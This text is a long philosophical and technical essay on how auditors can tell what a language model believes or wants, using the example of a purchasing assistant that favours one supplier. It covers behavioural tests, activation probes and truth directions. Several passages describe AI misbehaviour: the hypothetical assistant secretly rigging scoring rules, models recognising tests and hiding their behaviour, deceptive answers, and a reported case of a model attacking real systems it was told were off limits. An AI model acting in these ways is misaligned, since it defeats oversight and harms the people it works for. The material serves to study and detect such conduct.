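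The chess program could likewise count as thinking that it should get its queen out early, if this attribution predicts its play well. Cummins agrees that such attributions are common and useful, but he objects to making them without asking what in the system they correspond to. The attribution fits equally well whether the behaviour comes from the order of operations, the opponents' play or an executed rule, but what would stop the behaviour depends on which of these is the cause. Playing weaker opponents might stop it if the queen comes out only because good players draw it out, but not if the program is executing the rule.

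Neither dispositionalists nor interpretationists require beliefs and desires to have a particular inner structure, but they differ about what counts as evidence for them. Interpretationists rely on behaviour that an outside observer could interpret, while dispositionalists like Schwitzgebel also count private feelings and inferences. Dennett and Donald Davidson, both interpretationists, accept that two incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit someone's behaviour equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. For example, a desire for punctual deliveries and a desire that A win can each explain the assistant's recommendations, given a suitable belief. If no possible test of behaviour could separate the two explanations, an interpretationist would say there was nothing left to find out. A dispositionalist could still ask which inferences the assistant makes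 before it answers, and activations might provide evidence of those.

### Do dispositions need inner causes?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that dispositions don't explain behaviour. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and they argue that a disposition to act likewise produces an action only when a mental event occurs, such as the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist might answer that some underlying structure causes the behaviour. They reply that the dispositionalist must then say what kind of structure it is. Nobody has found a type of brain state that corresponds to a particular belief. If the structure is psychological, they see mental representations as the only serious candidates, and a dispositionalist who accepts those has given up what made the view distinctive.

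Their best evidence comes from a card-sorting experiment. People asked to make a pile of spades and clubs work faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to make a pile of cards that are not diamonds and not hearts, even though both instructions pick out the same cards. The difference makes sense if people represent the second instruction in a form that contains "not" and have to translate each card into that form. A dispositionalist can say that people who believe they have the second task are disposed to be slow, but this only restates the result.

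Schwitzgebel replies that we don't define a trait by its causes. Some internal structures must help explain why extraverts are outgoing, but nobody insists that extraverts must have an internal switch set to "E" for their behavior to have a causal explanation. He thinks the claim that every belief involves a representation with the same content has little more support than the claim about the switch, though he allows that the first might turn out to be true. In *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he says he would abandon dispositionalism if we could point to the structure that people have when they believe, for instance, that their daughter is at school.

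The objection works against anyone who thinks a list of dispositions is a complete explanation, but not against someone who uses the list only to define belief. The card experiment gives only limited support to representationalism, because it concerns an instruction that people are following at the time. A standing belief that is inactive for years might take a different form. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's choice between brain states and representations also leaves out mechanisms like Cummins's executed rule, which can explain a pattern of behaviour without representing it.

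Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum themselves accept that traits help us predict behaviour. If we know that someone is conscientious, we can infer that they probably don't leave dirty dishes in the sink, even if conscientiousness is not part of any mechanism. Similarly, an accurate list of the assistant's dispositions would be enough to warn the company. But an engineer who wanted to remove the preference for A would still need to know what causes it, and whether it has one cause or many.

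### One cause behind many answers

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies described tacit knowledge, a middle position between knowing a rule explicitly and merely conforming to it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies the idea to language models. A system knows a rule explicitly if it stores a statement of the rule, looks it up and uses it. It merely conforms to the rule if its outputs fit the rule, whatever goes on inside. It knows the rule tacitly if it stores no statement of the rule but a single inner mechanism produces all the behaviour that the rule describes.

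Mere conformity to a rule is a weak standard because one set of outputs can fit many rules. A network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs may fit both "pointed ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat". A picture of a dog with slit pupils could show which rule better fits the network's answers, but it would not reveal the mechanism that produces them. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this difficulty against Noam Chomsky's idea that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. He asked what makes one set of rules the set that guides speakers if several sets fit everything they say. Davies answers that the rule that guides a system is the one that matches the causes of its behaviour.

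Budding illustrates this with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. It answers "Paris" to every prompt about the Eiffel Tower and "Berlin" to every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate. If one component produces all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, the network tacitly knows where the tower is. If the network has a separate link from each prompt to its answer, it has only memorised a list. The answers are the same in both cases, but altering the component would change every answer about the tower, while altering one memorised link would change only one.

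We can express the test with two fractions:

generalisation = related answers that change ÷ all related answers

specificity = unrelated answers that stay the same ÷ all unrelated answers

If the network has a single component for the tower, altering it should bring both specificity and generalisation close to 1. If the network has instead memorised 50 links, altering one would leave specificity at 1 but give a generalisation of only 1/50, or 0.02.

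Davies denied that networks with distributed representations could pass his test. He required inputs with related meanings to share some property that sends them to the same mechanism, and he thought these networks had no such property. The word "coffee", for example, produces somewhat different activations in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the activations need only be similar, as long as the network processes them in the same way. As evidence she cites work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated answers unchanged. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, because neither effect was complete and later researchers found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well.

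The common-cause test suits an auditor better than the alternatives. Someone looking for an inner sentence has to know how the model encodes sentences, and a failed search may show only that they don't know the encoding. A purely dispositional description doesn't describe the inside of a model, so nothing found there could refute it. Davies's hypothesis predicts what will happen if we change a certain component, and we can test this without knowing how that component encodes anything.

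To run the test on the purchasing assistant, the auditor could collect 100 tenders in which it favours A without good reason, varying the language, layout and wording, then suppress a suspect component and run them again. If the preference disappears from nearly all of them, the component is probably a common cause. If it disappears only from tenders in one layout, the assistant probably has several separate habits. The unrelated questions should include some about A, such as where its head office is. Otherwise a component that merely recognises A's name would pass the test, since suppressing it would also remove the preference. A negative result is harder to interpret, because networks often have several components that do the same job, and another may take over from the suppressed one.

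The auditor cannot learn from a positive result alone what the component represents, or whether it represents anything. Budding follows Davies in not requiring the common cause to have a content of its own. Some philosophers also doubt that tacit knowledge is really knowledge, since speakers may follow a grammatical rule without having the concepts needed to state it, and may use it only to form sentences, whereas a belief is available for many purposes. A common cause behind the preference for A would therefore meet the causal part of propositional modularity, and perhaps the demand for discreteness, but the auditor would need other evidence to show that this cause represents the proposition that A is reliable.

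### Whether a model has a feature for everything it knows

Some researchers have hoped to make models safe by listing all their features with sparse autoencoders and checking the list for dangerous entries. In 2024 Lewis Smith, who studies the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, argued that this plan relies on the doubtful assumption that a network has a separate direction, with a meaning people can understand, for everything it knows. Smith accepted that researchers had found many such directions but denied that this made it likely that everything a network knows has one.

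One of Smith's examples was AlphaZero, a program that plays chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It may prefer one move to another because the search found that the first led to better results. The program must represent its choice somewhere, but it may not represent any reason for the choice apart from the search as a whole. Similarly, many animals promote their reproductive success through a large number of separate habits, without representing that success as a goal. Smith said he would be surprised to find a literal search like AlphaZero's in the weights of a language model. His examples therefore show that a system can pursue something effectively without having a feature for it, but not how often language models do so.

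Smith also doubted that longer lists would bring more understanding. A model could represent three colours and three shapes with six features and combine them as needed. A large enough autoencoder might instead list nine features, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". The longer list would hide how the model builds its representations. Even when an entry correctly describes a feature as responding to Arabic text, we still don't know from it whether the model recognises Arabic by its letters or by its grammar.

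In a later review of his argument, Smith concluded that he should have said outright that the assumption was wrong. He now thought that a version of the regress argument had refuted it all along. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for that concept, we still have to explain how the feature gets its meaning. Smith argues that features get their meaning from what the rest of the network does with them, so a list of features that leaves out their use can't be a complete account of what the model knows. He still considers autoencoders useful for exploring a model.

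The regress rules out a feature for every piece of know-how, but a particular commitment, such as a preference for A, may or may not have one. Smith's argument is therefore a stronger objection to promises that a model contains nothing dangerous than to searches for a specific danger. If an auditor finds a feature for making A win and shows that the assistant uses it, the finding stands even if much else in the model has no feature. But a tendency to deceive might be as tacit as AlphaZero's reasons, in which case it would not appear on any list of features. The common-cause test could still detect it. For example, cutting AlphaZero's search short would change many of the moves that depend on the search, even though no feature represents the reason for any of them.

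## Establishing from behaviour what a model is committed to

An auditor needs to show that the assistant prefers supplier A before looking for the cause. The company noticed the preference in ordinary tenders, where A may have won for good reasons that nobody recorded. The auditor writes 100 matched tenders in which A and B make equivalent offers. The two suppliers swap offers and positions on the page from one tender to the next, so that neither the wording nor the order favours A overall. An impartial assistant should choose A about 50 times.

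Suppose the model chooses A 68 times out of 100. If each choice were a fair coin toss, the expected count would be 50, with a standard error of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The observed count is 18 above 50, or 18/5 = 3.6 standard errors. With a fair coin, a difference that large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand sets of 100 tosses.

This calculation treats the tenders as independent. If the auditor had made all 100 by changing the dates in five originals, the assistant might in effect have made only five choices, and 68 wins would be much weaker evidence. The auditor should also repeat the test with other products and wordings, because a preference that appears in only one batch may come from the phrasing rather than from a standing commitment.

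### Three explanations and what they predict

The assistant may believe that A is more reliable, have the goal that A wins, or merely tend to favour A. Any of these would explain the 68 wins, so the auditor has to change the situation and see what happens to the preference.

In one test, the auditor adds a report that supplier A has missed half its deadlines. In another, the auditor adds a notice that A now trades under a new name, and uses that name throughout. In a third, the auditor asks the assistant to set the scoring rules before any offers arrive, and supplies a file showing that A usually offers long warranties at high prices. An assistant that wanted A to win could give warranties an unusually large share of the score, even if it had never favoured a supplier in that way before.

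| Explanation | A's reliability record proves poor | A has a new name | Favouring A needs an unfamiliar method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that A is more reliable | Preference weakens or disappears | Preference survives, if the assistant understands that it is the same firm | Assistant sets the rules to suit the company |
| Goal that A wins | Preference survives, perhaps with new reasons | Preference survives, on the same condition | Assistant sets the rules to suit A |
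| Mere tilt towards A | Preference survives | Preference disappears if the name triggered it | Assistant sets ordinary rules |

These predictions can fail for uninteresting reasons. An assistant that uses evidence badly might ignore the report on A's deadlines and still believe that A is reliable. The auditor can check this by giving it an equally bad report on B. If the report on B changes its choices and the report on A does not, poor use of evidence in general doesn't explain the difference. A tilt that depends on the layout of A's offers would remain after the change of name. An assistant with a goal might not think of rigging the scoring rules, so ordinary rules are only weak evidence that it has no goal. It could also have both a belief and a goal.

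The tests also need more tenders than the original finding did. Suppose A's wins fall from 68 to 55 in 100 after the bad report. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 6.8 percentage points, so the 13-point fall is 1.9 standard errors and could well be chance. With 400 tenders in each condition, the same fall would be 3.8 standard errors.

### Inferring a degree of belief from decisions

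Smolin and Wilder's study of kidney screening, Werewolf and social-science forecasts shows how to test for belief more precisely. Three of the 16 questions about each case asked how likely something was, for example that a patient had kidney disease. The other 13 asked for decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 presented four decision problems in three ways. In the kidney cases, the model was told the probability above which it should recommend screening, told that missing a sick patient was r times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offered a bet that gained r points if the patient was ill and lost one point otherwise.

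If the patient is ill with probability p, the bet gains pr − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). The version about costs has the same threshold. When r is 2, a model that follows its instructions should act whenever it assigns illness a probability above 1/3, however the question is worded.

If z is the degree of belief that Smolin and Wilder inferred for a case, their formula for the probability P that the model takes an action was

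ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β ln(z/(1 − z)), with β > 0

Here α measures how readily the model takes that action, and β measures how strongly the choice depends on z. Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief can only make the action more likely. Without a restriction like this, a number with enough decimal places could encode any list of answers, and a good fit would not be evidence of belief. Wilder argues in a blog post that any behaviour will fit some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences. We therefore need some standard for what a rational agent with a given belief would do before we can say that a system has that belief.

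The study covered nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the capable ones, z accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers it predicted. It still accounted for roughly 60 to 80% when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three ways of asking, or two of the three subjects, and tested it on the one left out. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable difference. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of z. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher degree of belief before acting if the decision was called a bet.

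An auditor could adapt this method to compare the assistant's thresholds for A and B. Suppose a late delivery would do the same harm in either case, but the assistant accepts A without a backup when it thinks punctual delivery is 60% likely, and accepts B without one only at 80%. A belief about A's punctuality can't explain that difference, but a goal or a tilt could. However, Smolin and Wilder use the model's own stated probabilities to fix the scale of z, so an assistant that wanted A to win and consistently overstated A's punctuality would look as if it believed what it said.

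Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state. Each of their questions included the full case description, so a model could have stored one estimate and reused it, or worked out a similar one each time. Their last experiment suggests that the belief forms partly during the conversation. They had two models write five passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per subject, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which passage the model had written. An auditor should therefore question the assistant in the session in which it recommended A, because it may not hold the same belief in a new one.

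### When the goal is unknown too

Smolin and Wilder could infer beliefs from decisions because they told the models what to aim for. But an auditor looking for a hidden goal can't assume that the model has only the aims in its instructions. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda compare language models with animals in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A biologist can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, and can then infer what it believes from where it goes. Someone observing a language model may know neither what the model wants nor what it believes.

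In 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw an explanation of this kind. In a cybersecurity exercise, its model Claude Mythos 5 was told that it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up gave it access, and it took harmful actions against real systems. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic at first concluded that it had acted this way because it believed the systems were simulated. If that explanation were right, evidence that the systems were real should have stopped it.

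Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the middle of the exercise with altered evidence. At one point, signs of a real network raised the share of runs in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. The model abandoned its original route in every run only when a line stated outright that the machine was on the public internet. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

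The model's statements about the simulation were evidently a poor guide to what controlled its actions. But a fixed goal of finishing the task no matter what doesn't fit either, because the plain statement stopped it. Part of the explanation may be closer to a tendency than a fixed goal. Anthropic suspects that the model tended to continue whatever it was already doing. A reminder of which systems were in bounds stopped the model in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it.

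### Lies, roles and changed beliefs

Prompts also make it harder to tell what a model believes from what it says. Suppose the company's instructions to the assistant include the sentence "A is our most trusted partner", and the assistant then tells a manager that A is more reliable. The assistant may be saying something it believes is false, playing a loyal employee, or reporting a belief it has just formed from the instructions.

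Smith, Chughtai and Nanda show how easily an observer can mistake fiction for deception. In one example from MASK, a set of tests that put models under pressure to lie, the prompt makes the model a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and calm expression, as a novelist would, and someone writing a scene is not trying to deceive the reader. Most of the models they asked also rated MASK prompts as much less likely to occur in real use than prompts from actual applications, and Gemini often guessed that a safety researcher had written the MASK prompts.

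Other prompts seem to change what a model believes. After a MASK prompt, the message "You can stop roleplaying now" nearly always led Gemini to give its real identity. The same message rarely worked when the instructions said that Gemini was Qwen, another company's model, but it did work when they said "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and his colleagues infer that the plain statement had changed Gemini's belief about what it was. The evidence is suggestive, but a model that merely follows instructions could behave the same way, because telling it to stop roleplaying cancels an instruction to pretend but does not contradict a statement that it is Qwen.

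An apparent lie can also be a clumsy attempt to obey. Gemma 3 27B sometimes gave a wrong answer when the user claimed that the right one would help build a weapon. It often added that it was trying to frustrate the user, which would defeat the purpose of lying. Smith and his colleagues think it may have been trying both to refuse and to follow an instruction to reply with a single letter.

The auditor of the purchasing assistant can first delete the sentence about the trusted partner. If the preference for A disappears, the preference depended on that sentence. The auditor can then restore the sentence, tell the assistant to drop any role, and ask it whether to insure against late delivery by each supplier. If it insures against B and not against A, that is some evidence it treated the sentence as information about A and not just as a script.

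### Believing and merely accepting

The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers can't identify a model's beliefs from its internal states without studying how it behaves in many contexts. They object to the common procedure of finding a promising internal state and comparing it with a list of features of belief. One such list requires the state to be usually accurate, fit with other such states, work across subjects and guide what the model writes.

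Friedman and Duede's main objection is that a state could have all these features without being a belief. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, distinguishes believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A manager may plan as if every delivery will be a week late while believing that most will arrive on time. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, but what we accept can change with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that existing probes can detect this difference. Detecting it requires varying the stakes and the evidence separately.

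For example, the auditor could show the assistant the same record of A's deliveries in a tender for pencils and in one for hospital ventilators. If the assistant merely accepts that A is reliable, it might stop doing so when lives depend on the delivery. But a believer's decisions can also change. Someone who is 80% confident that A will be on time should pay for a backup whenever lateness would be more than five times as bad as paying for the backup, which may well be true for ventilators but not for pencils. The auditor therefore has to find out whether the assistant's degree of belief changes with the stakes, and not just its decision. Smolin and Wilder's method could help, because it infers the degree of belief from many decisions with known costs.

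Friedman and Duede list four things a tester can vary: the model's weights and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and the earlier text in its context. They illustrate the last with an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models about issues such as banning single-use plastics and observed whether they chose disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models had debated or read about the issue, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Similarly, an assistant that has read 200 pages of A's brochures may have a preference that a newly started one lacks.

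Friedman and Duede also recommend severe tests, which a claim would almost certainly fail if it were false. The matched tenders are a severe test of the claim that the assistant favours A, since an impartial assistant would hardly ever choose A 68 times. But an assistant with a goal or a tilt would choose A just as often as one that believes A is more reliable, so the tenders do not severely test the claim that the assistant has this belief.

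Friedman and Duede base their approach on an example from neuroscience. Researchers studying how certain fish sense electric fields had applied signals to the whole fish. After observing how the fish caught prey, they tried smaller, local signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. The example supports studying behaviour first, but it also shows the value of looking inside, since observing behaviour showed the researchers what to look for but did not by itself reveal the mechanism.

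### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them, however much the auditor varies the context. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may act strategically when they detect that they are being observed. They also accept that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and they regard the caution this calls for as a strength of their approach. But an auditor most needs to know whether behaviour in tests carries over to real use.

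Many models can tell tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify records of conversations and coding sessions as one or the other. If we pick one record of each kind at random, the models' scores rank the pair correctly 76 to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The experiment did not measure whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

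A model can recognise that it is being tested without saying so. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being in a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* describes a case where Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not produce meaningful results because the model was too aware of being tested.

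Telling a model that it is being tested can also change which considerations it responds to. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, and varied five facts, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, the number of civilian victims had the largest effect on 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success. An auditor who announced the test would therefore have described a different decision rule from the one the models otherwise followed.

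However, the sentence may have worked as an instruction, since it announces a test and also names the values being tested. Evidence from less direct cues is weaker. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues of the compliance gap, which is the difference between how often a model complies when it thinks its answers are observed and when it thinks they are not. The gap exceeded 1% in only five of 25 models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are in a test. So recognising a test does not usually lead a model to disguise its behaviour, but this is limited reassurance to an auditor, who is looking for the unusual model that does.

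The auditor can make the test harder to recognise by swapping the suppliers' names in copies of the company's real tenders and sending them through the ordinary purchasing system. The auditor can then run the same tenders again as an announced audit and compare the results. Suppose A wins 68 in 100 tenders without the announcement and 51 with it. An assistant that sincerely believed A to be more reliable would have no obvious reason to change its recommendations, but one that wanted A to win would have a reason to hide that. But the tilt towards A might also disappear because the announcement changed the text that triggered it. If A wins half the time in both conditions, the assistant may be impartial, or it may have recognised both as tests.

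Activations might help with that last case. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use in all six models examined, though this does not show that the models used the distinction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They could confirm that the adjustment had worked because they had trained the hidden behaviour themselves, but the auditor of the purchasing assistant would not know in advance what behaviour to expect.

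## Searching activations for a belief

Supplier A's 68 wins in 100 matched tenders show that the assistant favours A, but not whether it believes anything about A. To find out, the auditor might train a probe on the assistant's activations. Even a probe that classifies every tender correctly can mislead the auditor about what the assistant represents.

### A comparison the network may never make

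Suppose that a small network reads two offers and holds the prices in two units. When A asks 40 and B asks 55, the activations are (40, 55). The auditor trains a probe to tell whether A is cheaper, and it learns the weights −1 and 1. Its score is

(−1 × 40) + (1 × 55) = 15

The score is positive whenever A is cheaper and negative whenever B is, so the probe is always correct. But the probe itself does the subtraction. The network might only copy the prices into a table, or it might recommend A whenever A costs less than 50, without comparing the two offers.

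The auditor can tell these cases apart by changing the activations and checking whether the recommendation changes. Setting them to (48, 45) makes B cheaper but keeps A under 50. A network that compares prices should switch to B, while a network that only checks A against the limit should stay with A. Setting them to (60, 75) keeps A cheaper but puts it over the limit, so only the network that checks the limit should drop A. If neither change affects the recommendation, the network is probably not using the prices to choose.

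Even if the recommendation follows the comparison, the network may have no separate state with the content that A is cheaper, because it could compare the prices in the same step that produces the recommendation. Steering along the probe's direction can't settle this, because it changes both prices. Removing that direction from (40, 55) gives (47.5, 47.5), so the network would have no price difference to favor A, but it would also misquote both offers. If a third unit held the result of the comparison, the auditor could reverse that unit and leave the prices alone. The network would then recommend B as the cheaper supplier while still quoting 40 and 55, which would be good evidence of a separate state.

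Several probes can also read the same underlying state. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a model rated stories after each sentence for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. Linear probes predicted the ratings well from activations the model produced while reading the story, before any question about emotion. Both the ratings and the activations lay near a low-dimensional surface, on which the six emotions were arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions by pleasantness and intensity. Steering towards one emotion moved the story's position on this surface. The probes' outputs therefore look more like six readings of one position than like six separate beliefs, such as that the story is sad.

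### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Finding a concept is easier than finding a proposition. The concepts *A* and *cheaper* may both be active whether the assistant reads that A is cheaper or that A is not cheaper, as with *kill* and *humans*. A probe for the proposition has to separate these cases. A probe for the attitude also has to distinguish believing that A is cheaper from wanting it to be so or merely having read it in A's brochure.

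Experiments with stories about mistaken characters suggest that a model can store a content separately from whether it is a character's belief or a fact. When a story says that Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red, capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what colour the cup is. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* traces this to two mechanisms, a slot that holds a colour and a router, active where the question appears, that selects whether the answer follows Anna's belief or reality.

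The main evidence comes from transplanting activations. A subspace identified using questions about belief also controlled the answers to questions about reality, and vice versa. Exchanging its contents moved the answer 87 to 95% of the way in three models, compared with a floor of 3%. The subspace seems to represent "blue" the same way whether the cup is blue or Anna only believes it is. An auditor who decoded the subspace alone would find the colour but not whose view it was. The experiment concerns beliefs that the model ascribes to a character, so it doesn't show whether or how a model marks its own beliefs.

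### Assembling a proposition from its parts

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) reported the Greg and Italy finding in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. They wanted to recover whole propositions from activations without training a separate probe for each. They used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 with 40 layers and 5,120 units in each activation vector. Each text named two people and gave their countries, occupations and favourite foods, for six propositions in total.

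Take the text "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru." The method has three steps.

1. **Detect the words.** For each country, the researchers average the activations that go with it and subtract the average for all countries, which leaves one direction per country. At each token, the probe computes a score for every country and picks the highest, or reports that there is no country if all the scores fall below a threshold. Similar probes detect names, occupations and foods. This step yields Greg, Laura, Italy and Peru, but not who lives where.
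2. **Measure binding.** Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt, in *How do language models bind entities in context?*, had found that activations also contain a binding vector, which is similar for words that belong together. The activations for "Greg" and "Italy" thus share something that those for "Greg" and "Peru" do not. Feng and colleagues looked for the subspace that contains these vectors and kept its 50 most important dimensions.
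3. **Assemble the propositions.** For each country, the program finds the name with the most similar binding vector. It pairs Italy with Greg and outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy), then pairs Peru with Laura.

The similarity between tokens s and t is

d(s, t) = w₁²s₁t₁ + w₂²s₂t₂ + … + w₅₀²s₅₀t₅₀

where sᵢ and tᵢ are the two tokens' coordinates in the binding subspace and wᵢ measures how much dimension i matters. The similarity is high when the two tokens have large coordinates of the same sign in the dimensions that matter most.

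To check that the model uses this subspace, the researchers used a kind of swap that tests for sentence-like structure. They swapped two names' activations within the subspace and left the other dimensions unchanged. The model then answered questions as though the two people had exchanged countries. Swaps in random subspaces either did not have this effect or also exchanged the names.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and their Spanish translations. For comparison, they asked the model directly, with questions such as "What is the occupation of John?" They also made the model answer wrongly, in one condition by starting the text with the instruction "Always answer the opposite," and in another by fine-tuning the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts.

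| Text | All six propositions correct: asking the model | All six correct: probes | Average overlap: asking the model | Average overlap: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences, "opposite" instruction | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, "opposite" instruction | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
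| Spanish stories, model fine-tuned to answer wrongly | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

Overlap is the number of propositions that are in both the output and the correct list, divided by the number that are in either. If the correct list has six propositions and the output has five of them plus a wrong one, the overlap is 5/7, or about 0.71. The "opposite" instruction barely changed the probes' overlap scores, and the probes recovered most of the content even from the model that had learned to answer wrongly in Spanish. So the model's activations contained the content of the texts while its answers contradicted them.

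The probes still showed some bias. When a text gave a person's gender and occupation, the model tended to get the gender wrong if the pairing went against a stereotype, as with a female chief executive. The binding measure made the same kind of mistake, though less often. Bias therefore seems to affect how the model connects the words as well as how it answers. Similarly, the purchasing assistant might misread a tender in A's favour and attribute A's late deliveries to B. A propositional probe could reveal that error, but only if the auditor compared its output with the tender.

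The method also detects less than its notation suggests. The program adds the relation LivesIn whenever it finds a country, rather than detecting the relation itself, because in these texts a country can only be where someone lives. It might well output LivesIn(Greg, Italy) even for a text saying that Greg has left Italy or doesn't live there. The output "Reliable(A)" also wouldn't show that the assistant believed A's brochure, since the probes recover the content of a text. In texts about three people, the binding measure separated the second and third poorly, although swaps between those two still worked, and a tender with a dozen suppliers would be much harder.

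Feng and colleagues hoped to extend their approach to situations that change as a text goes on. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) suggests this may be difficult. In its experiments, models read about the changing contents of seven boxes. Probes could not recover the current contents of all the boxes from Llama-3.1-70B's activations at the last token. The model may work out what is in a box when asked about it, rather than keep an up-to-date list. If the purchasing assistant works this way, the auditor may not be able to read everything the assistant takes to be true about the suppliers from a single place at the end of a tender.

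### Directions for truth

A truth probe is meant to detect whether a model treats a statement as true, which propositional probes don't measure. Researchers train it on the model's activations at the last token of many true and false statements.

Early attempts failed on negated statements. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe adding negated statements, such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a list of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences. A probe that had learned only whether *penguins* and *fly* belong together would fail in this way.

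Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labelled examples by using logic instead. If p⁺ is the probability that a probe gives a statement and p⁻ the probability it gives the negation, they looked for a direction on which

p⁺ + p⁻ ≈ 1

Herrmann and Levinstein object that properties other than truth also meet this condition. For example, if most Westerners believe a statement, they usually don't believe its negation. This method was also fragile in their tests.

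Later probes have done better, particularly with more capable models. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion weights and found that the truth signal occupies only two to eight dimensions. Within that space, checking whether a statement lies closer to the average true statement or the average false one worked as well as a trained probe. With the small model GPT-2, 25 labelled examples gave 90% of the performance of the full data. Steering also changed how often models produced falsehoods, so the signal has some effect on what they write.

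So few dimensions could hardly encode the contents of thousands of facts, but they could encode a true-or-false label, something like Fodor's belief box, that the model applies to many statements.

But a low score need not mean that the model takes a statement to be false. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that a model distinguishes statements that are merely false from those that could not be true. A probe separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 79%, where guessing gives 50%. Classifiers given only sequences of words or characters scored 49% and 52%, so the probe was probably not relying on superficial differences in wording. Yet when the model was asked to sort the statements into four categories, it was right only 55.3% of the time. As with the propositional probes, the model's activations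 contained distinctions that its answers did not reliably reflect.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet before we call it belief-like. All four come in degrees.

Accuracy requires the representation to usually mark statements correctly where we expect the model to know the truth. Without accuracy, beliefs could not help explain why the model performs well. But researchers can only test accuracy on settled questions, where truth coincides with properties such as being easy to verify online. An auditor wants to use the probe on unsettled questions, such as whether A is more reliable than B.

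Coherence means that the scores should be logically consistent. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should score about the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and if a statement scores high, its negation should score low. The probe should also work on compound statements. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should not believe it is both even and odd.

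Uniformity means that the same decoding method should work across subjects. If a direction that researchers found using cities and numbers also works for suppliers, the auditor can use it without a set of known truths about A. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly a matter of convenience. A model that tracked the truth in many piecemeal ways would still have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation of truth for the auditor to find.

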